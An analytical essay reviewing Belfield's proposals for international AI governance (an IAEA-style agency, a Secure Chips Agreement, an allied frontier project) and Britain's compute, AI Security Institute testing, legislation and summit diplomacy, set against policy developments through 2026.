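Belfield's 2024 paper proposes an International AI Agency that would help states find out what others are doing. Modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would develop safety and security standards for frontier AI, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and promote research and shared access to the benefits. This last task gives countries without a frontier developer a reason to join. The IAEA has a similar dual mandate to spread peaceful nuclear technology and keep it out of weapons.

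The agency would grow slowly out of the AI summits and the national institutes that test models. At first it would do little more than check whether companies had published what they promised. Remote checks on chips would come later, followed by inspections of the largest data centres. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips for tampering with the monitoring features, so that they learned no trade secrets. The IAEA, founded in 1957, developed in a similar way. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members did not agree a model for inspections until the early 1970s.

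Belfield answers earlier criticisms of the nuclear analogy. Critics said that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about the danger from AI. He replies that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new generation of models will produce evidence on the dangers they don't yet agree on. Critics also said that AI is intangible software. Belfield accepts that this is true of a finished model but not of the training run, which he expected to need 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. He recognises that this answer holds only while frontier training needs very large amounts of compute.

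The remaining criticism was that the IAEA itself had failed. Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. That is a fair reply, but monitoring can't stop a state that is determined to build a bomb. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

A more serious problem is that Belfield doesn't expect China to join. He cites general hostility, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of espionage, and concludes that an agency of US allies is more likely. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was a founding member of the IAEA. An agency without China could still harmonise the allies' rules, but it couldn't tell them whether China was sprinting, which is what Belfield most wanted them to find out in his 2022 essay.

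The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to obey the agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may not export nuclear material to states that lack IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards.

Suppose a Gulf state wants to build a very large data centre. It passes a law on frontier training runs, registers its chips and lets the agency monitor them, and the members then allow the sale. If it expels the inspectors two years later, it keeps the chips it has but can't buy the next generation. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would work because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations make old ones uncompetitive within months or years, whereas enriched uranium stays usable. But losing access would only hold the state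 back from the frontier. Better algorithms let old chips do more each year, so it could eventually train a model as dangerous as today's.

The agreement needs few founding members, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects these countries to join partly to prevent "compute havens", countries whose lax rules would attract developers.

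He considers three objections: smuggling, hierarchy and tension with China. On smuggling, he wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant". That is no longer a safe assumption, because AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. This is nearly a third of the power Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to use, although the chips are presumably spread over many sites.

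Belfield admits that the agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could seem unfair because it would allow only some countries to have a dangerous technology. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers who might resent it. He argues that the agreement would be less hostile to China than existing export controls, because it would let China earn access instead of simply cutting it off.

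American policy has since made this bargain harder to offer. Belfield thought the controls had enough support in both parties to last for the foreseeable future. They have lasted, but ABC News reports that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements. China had therefore gained a route to advanced chips without adopting anything like the agency's standards.

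The policy then tightened again. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies could legally rent processors abroad that they were not allowed to buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats such remote access as an export and requires a licence for it. Belfield's agreement restricts shipments of chips, so it would need a similar extension. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate these sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips. A government that accepts inspectors in return for chips has to believe that it will receive the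 chips and that states refusing inspectors will not. After two reversals within a year, it would have little reason to believe either.

### The allied project

The most ambitious proposal in the paper is a US-led partnership that would train frontier models together. Its members would be liberal democracies, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and EU states, and the main chip and AI companies. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading because CERN's work has little military use. He prefers to compare the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share the costs and receive different levels of access. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

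The partners would start with a pilot. They would commit in advance to buy the next generation of chips, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model, with thorough testing throughout. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster every year or two. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips to the project first, or even only to the project, and private developers would get them a generation later. Belfield admits that this would concentrate power by reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and he wants Congress and the courts to oversee the project.

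He compares the allied project with one run by private companies and one run by a single government, ranking them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Property | Allied | National | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people accept it as fair) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure (outsiders can't steal the model) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe (no release before thorough testing) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-adversarial (no harmful racing) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
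| Peaceful (little risk of conflict) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasible (could really happen) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum of ranks** | **10** | **16** | **16** |

The sums are weak evidence for the allied project, despite its apparently wide lead, because the ranks are Belfield's own judgments. Adding them also gives every property the same weight and treats a narrow win like a huge one. The totals depend on which properties are listed, too. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" overlap considerably and have identical ranks, and merging them would break the tie between private and national projects, 14 to 13.

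Feasibility shouldn't be in the sum. An allied project that never happens is neither safe nor legitimate, so its last place on feasibility reduces the value of its five first places. The private column also seems to describe companies as they were in 2024. Belfield's domestic rules would require them to prove that their training runs were safe and to protect their models from theft. A regulated private sector might do much better on both rows.

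### Whether a clear lead calms a race

In 2022 Belfield thought a mistaken sprint would most likely be an American project, perhaps with allies, prompted by fear of China. Two years later he proposed an American project with allies and listed a "clear lead" over any Chinese one among its advantages. He was aware of the tension, and the paper offers two ways to resolve it.

His first argument is that a developer that is years ahead, rather than weeks, has time to delay a release for more tests. His second starts from a rival's worst fear, which is that one leader will secretly decide to use advanced AI against it. Belfield thinks such a plan would be hard to keep secret if it involved several governments and companies. The partners would also have to tell one another when training runs started and what the tests found, and they could share some of this with China to reassure it.

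The way Belfield expects the project to work weakens the argument about surprise. The clusters would be on American soil under American security, and the US government would make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. The allies could withdraw in protest, but some depend on the United States for their defence. They would probably notice a training run that lasted months, but might not notice the use of a finished model until it was under way.

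The argument about time has more support. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and concludes that it can probably slow down without losing much. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has reached a position close to Belfield's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies could coordinate to gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

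Leaders may not use the time, however. Amodei writes in the November essay that Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards the legislation he proposes, which would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. But earlier that month ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Belfield's historical cases also give reason for doubt. By 1961 the United States had ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and it kept building more.

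A lead also has to be tolerable to the country that is behind. Belfield's paper gives a rival that can't win three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten to escalate through cyberattacks, blockades or military strikes. He hopes for an agreement but doesn't show why China would choose one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) likewise asks Amodei how China would react to the overwhelming advantage he wants America to have.

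The early signs are poor. Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile response. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade, but with the aim of winning a deal that limits both countries.

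Salib's point is the strongest argument against the allied project, which by Belfield's own account would prolong China's inability to compete at the frontier. The Secure Chips Agreement is more promising because it offers China chips in return for inspections. But the two proposals conflict. If the allied project eventually bought all the newest chips, as Belfield suggests it might, a country that had accepted every inspection would still have to wait a chip generation for them.

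## What Britain should build, regulate and convene

Britain makes none of the advanced chips that Belfield's international schemes depend on, and it owns few of them. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025), put Britain's share of the world's computing power at about 3%, much of it poorly suited to AI. But a British government can buy compute for public use, test other people's models and bring governments together.

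### Compute for the public

In 2022 the government's Future of Compute Review examined how much computing power the country would need. *Future of compute review*, a submission by AI governance experts from universities, industry and government, made two recommendations. They rested on the same argument for governing AI through compute that Belfield and his colleagues set out at length in 2024.

The first recommendation was to give academics more compute. Whoever has the large machines decides what AI gets built, and universities had far fewer than companies. The group thought better-equipped academics could scrutinise commercial systems and work on problems with longer-term benefits.

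The second was that the government should monitor the use of compute in tiers, with closer oversight of larger users. For example, a language laboratory that asked a public computing centre for 50 chips for a week would get them after an ordinary application. A team that asked for 5,000 chips for three months, enough for a training run nearly as large as GPT-4's, would first have to show that it would use them responsibly or agree to let outsiders examine the finished system.

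The Review took up only the academic half, recommending a national AI Research Resource for universities. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called the Review a missed opportunity because it gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and made no practical recommendations for addressing them. Belfield is not one of the response's five named authors, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where he worked, published it jointly with OpenAI and two other organisations.

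The response proposed that AI companies report training runs above a very high threshold, starting with a voluntary pilot and perhaps moving to licences later. Cloud companies would check the identity of their very largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Academics would also get access to AI companies' finished models so they could study frontier AI, which would cost less than buying them enough chips to build their own.

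In 2023, Labour for the Long Term, a group aligned with the Labour Party, asked for a much larger sum, £11 billion, for a national AI cloud and "BritGPT", a British large language model. These were meant to provide public goods that the market underfunds, such as safety research, which benefits people who never pay for it. The figure is the group's and shouldn't be read as Belfield's own estimate.

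The Labour government elected in 2024 chose a cheaper plan. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford drew up at ministers' request, recommended expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Six months later, the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) committed up to £2 billion, including over £1 billion for that expansion and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. That is less than a fifth of what Labour for the Long Term wanted, and none of the Roadmap's ten actions is to train a national language model.

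The 2022 group got the academic compute it asked for, but that doesn't show that its evidence persuaded anyone. Earlier reviews had also found the public machines too small, and researchers routinely asked for more time on them than was available. Tiered monitoring has not been introduced. The Roadmap promises to direct compute to the most valuable research and national priorities, but none of its actions makes checks stricter for larger jobs.

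The planned machines are large by academic standards. Under the Roadmap, the AI Research Resource would have a peak speed of 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025, or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, rising to 420 by 2030. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed. At a tenth of it, the 2025 machines would take about 18 months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 2030 machines about four weeks, if they were used for nothing else. But a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would take the 2030 machines about 150 years.

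The Tony Blair Institute argues on grounds of cost that Britain "cannot and should not" try to train frontier models. It expected some models to cost as much as $100 billion to train by 2030, and British industry pays four times as much for electricity as American industry does. The institute would rather Britain concentrated on using AI well in hospitals, schools, government and business, which also requires more data centres than the country has. In his 2024 paper, Belfield likewise expected the cost of frontier training to exclude all but the richest companies and states, which was one of his reasons for proposing an allied project.

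Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs makes the gap look smaller, because by 2030 Britain's public machines could handle a training run as large as those behind most of the company's 2026 models. But that would be about four years after Anthropic, and a competitive model also takes many experiments before the final run. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, at its late-2026 rate, would use up £11 billion in four or five months.

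BritGPT might still be worth having if it did not aim to be the best model in the world. But anyone can already download capable models for free. Many of these are Chinese, and the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such foreign systems could become widely embedded in the British economy. A public model would have to justify its cost by being easier to trust, for instance because outsiders could inspect its training data.

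Copyright is another obstacle. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in autumn 2026 that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thinks Narayan overstated the position. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and the usual penalty for copying without permission is a civil lawsuit. But licensing the enormous datasets needed is expensive, and a government could hardly build BritGPT on material it had no right to use.

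### Testing without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 to bring technical experts into government. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and took its present name in February 2025.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that institutes of this kind should test whether each new generation of frontier models helps people make weapons or attack computer networks. They should also track how well models act on their own, plan over long periods and do AI research. They would share the results with allied institutes and probably publish them, with sensitive details removed. If several institutes agreed on the best way to run a test and their governments wrote it into national rules, that would create an international standard.

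He also thought the institutes might specialise, with one studying how models work internally and another measuring how much a model helps an amateur in a biology laboratory. Companies would also benefit, because they wouldn't have to give each government the same information in a different format. The first round of tests would show whether governments and companies found the institutes useful.

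AISI has largely met the standard for technical skill. The committee calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise, and Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, says it has over a hundred technical experts. Its tests have also produced important findings. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

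But AISI is not a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, learn of an incident, or get a company to act when it and AISI disagree about a model's safety. Belfield opened his 2024 paper by saying that frontier AI regulation was "now government policy" in Britain and elsewhere, and gave AISI as the British example. More than two years later, the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

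The committee listed ten gaps, several of which Belfield's domestic regime would have filled. AISI has no legal right of access to models. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release, or keep their training and internal use of models under adequate controls, and the government has no power to stop a dangerous deployment. The committee also wanted compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, compensation for people whom AI harms, and stronger safeguards for models that a developer can't recall once people have downloaded them. Belfield had set liability aside, and his release rules are less useful against a foreign developer that puts its model online.

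Narayan compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The comparison is apt but awkward for the government, because Britain now has inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

### Why the government resists a law

Pressure for legislation grew through the autumn of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was the wrong approach. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", but about two weeks later he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New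 AI Security Plans* that ministers planned smaller changes to existing law and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, a principle he wanted other countries to adopt (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The following Saturday Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for independent researchers to examine advanced models before their commercial release, much as regulators assess aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared AISI's funding of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of over £2 trillion, which is about 25,000 times as much.

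The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release. He argued that Britain depends on foreign models and might lose access to them if it acted alone. He also doubted that rules would be much use if there were nobody to regulate. Britain relies instead on sector regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

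Reynolds identifies a real weakness in applying Belfield's domestic regime to Britain. The United States could deny chips to most frontier developers that broke the rules, but Britain could deny them only to companies that wanted to train in Britain. The recent copyright case between Getty Images and Stability AI shows how easily training can fall outside national law. Breese recounts that Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

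Britain can use access to its market to influence AI developers. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in the country. A developer might refuse those terms and withdraw, which would quickly affect British organisations that subscribe to its AI services. Developers still sell in the EU even though its AI Act imposes duties on large models, but this is only partly reassuring because Britain is a much smaller market and they would lose less by leaving it.

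How likely a developer is to leave depends on what the law requires of it. Leading companies already let AISI test some models early, so a duty to continue would add little burden. A duty to report serious incidents should also be tolerable. A British power to delay a worldwide release would be much harder for them to accept. Reynolds's warning is therefore strongest against Belfield's final step, approval for release, and fairly weak against legally required access for testers.

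Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. If they are right, AISI's access already depends on Parliament giving no one the power to act on AISI's findings. That is a poor basis for a safety institute, even if ministers are sensible to avoid a quarrel this year.

People also disagree about which harms to address first. Breese describes legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI has already done, such as a false intelligence report that could have led to military escalation. Legal access for testers would also help with some present harms but would do little about others, such as the effects of heavy AI use on mental health. Belfield said his focus on frontier AI did not imply that other kinds of AI mattered less.

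### From Bletchley to the G20

Belfield thought the AI summits served three purposes. They let rival countries share evidence, as when Britain published a paper on frontier risks at Bletchley. They gave governments an occasion for announcements, and the United States issued its executive order on AI just before Bletchley. They also allowed states and companies to agree on common rules. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on what they would do as their models became more dangerous.

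Each host ran its own summit, so nobody had the continuing job of checking whether companies kept such promises. In 2024 Belfield suggested a permanent secretariat under the host government. Between summits, it would follow up with companies on their commitments and keep talks going among states.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) examined the question in much more detail before the Paris summit of February 2025. Belfield is a main co-author. The 30 authors come from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, and several are based in China. They wanted the summits to focus on the most capable AI systems because no other international forum did.

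| Question | Practice up to Paris | What Velasco and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Settled case by case | Regions take turns, and leading AI countries within each region bid two years ahead |
| Who organises? | The host government | A small team that stays from one summit to the next, working with the host's staff |
| Who attends? | The host decides: 28 participants at Bletchley, over 90 countries expected in Paris | A small group on governing advanced AI, and a larger one on its public benefits |
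| Who sets the agenda? | The host | Three successive hosts agree a plan covering several years |
| How often? | Every six to nine months | Once a year, with smaller meetings in between |

The paper recommends a small core secretariat that could grow later, which is less than Belfield had proposed alone. A fully independent secretariat would offer the most continuity, but it would need money and long negotiations, and its location could cause trouble. For example, China might distrust a secretariat at the OECD because China isn't a member. The recommendation doesn't prove that Belfield had changed his mind, since the paper notes that its authors don't necessarily agree with everything it recommends.

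The paper also recognises that institutional design matters less than whether leaders want the summits to succeed. Heads of government took the early ones seriously partly because each host could shape its own event. A stronger secretariat would make the series more consistent, but might give a prime minister less reason to put effort into it. A secretariat could also do little about political disagreement, as the Paris summit soon showed when Britain and the United States declined to sign its declaration.

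Burnham's government has since turned to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, where it hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants to be able to introduce domestic protections before the negotiations finish. Narayan expects AISI to help develop the technical standards. Henry de Zoete, a primary author of the summit paper, is one of AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Someone who knows the paper's proposals well is therefore close to the negotiations, but this doesn't show that the government has adopted them.

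The G20 has some advantages over a new series of summits. The United States and China both belong, and heads of government are expected to attend. But Velasco and colleagues had named the G20 among the forums that deal with AI but don't focus on the most capable systems. Its membership is also a poor fit for Belfield's plans. The Netherlands, home of ASML, is on the paper's list of possible members for the smaller group but not in the G20, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, is in neither.

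A G20 presidency lasts only a year. If companies or states make promises in the Manchester Compact, somebody will have to check whether they keep them after Britain hands over the chair. Belfield wanted a permanent secretariat to do this.
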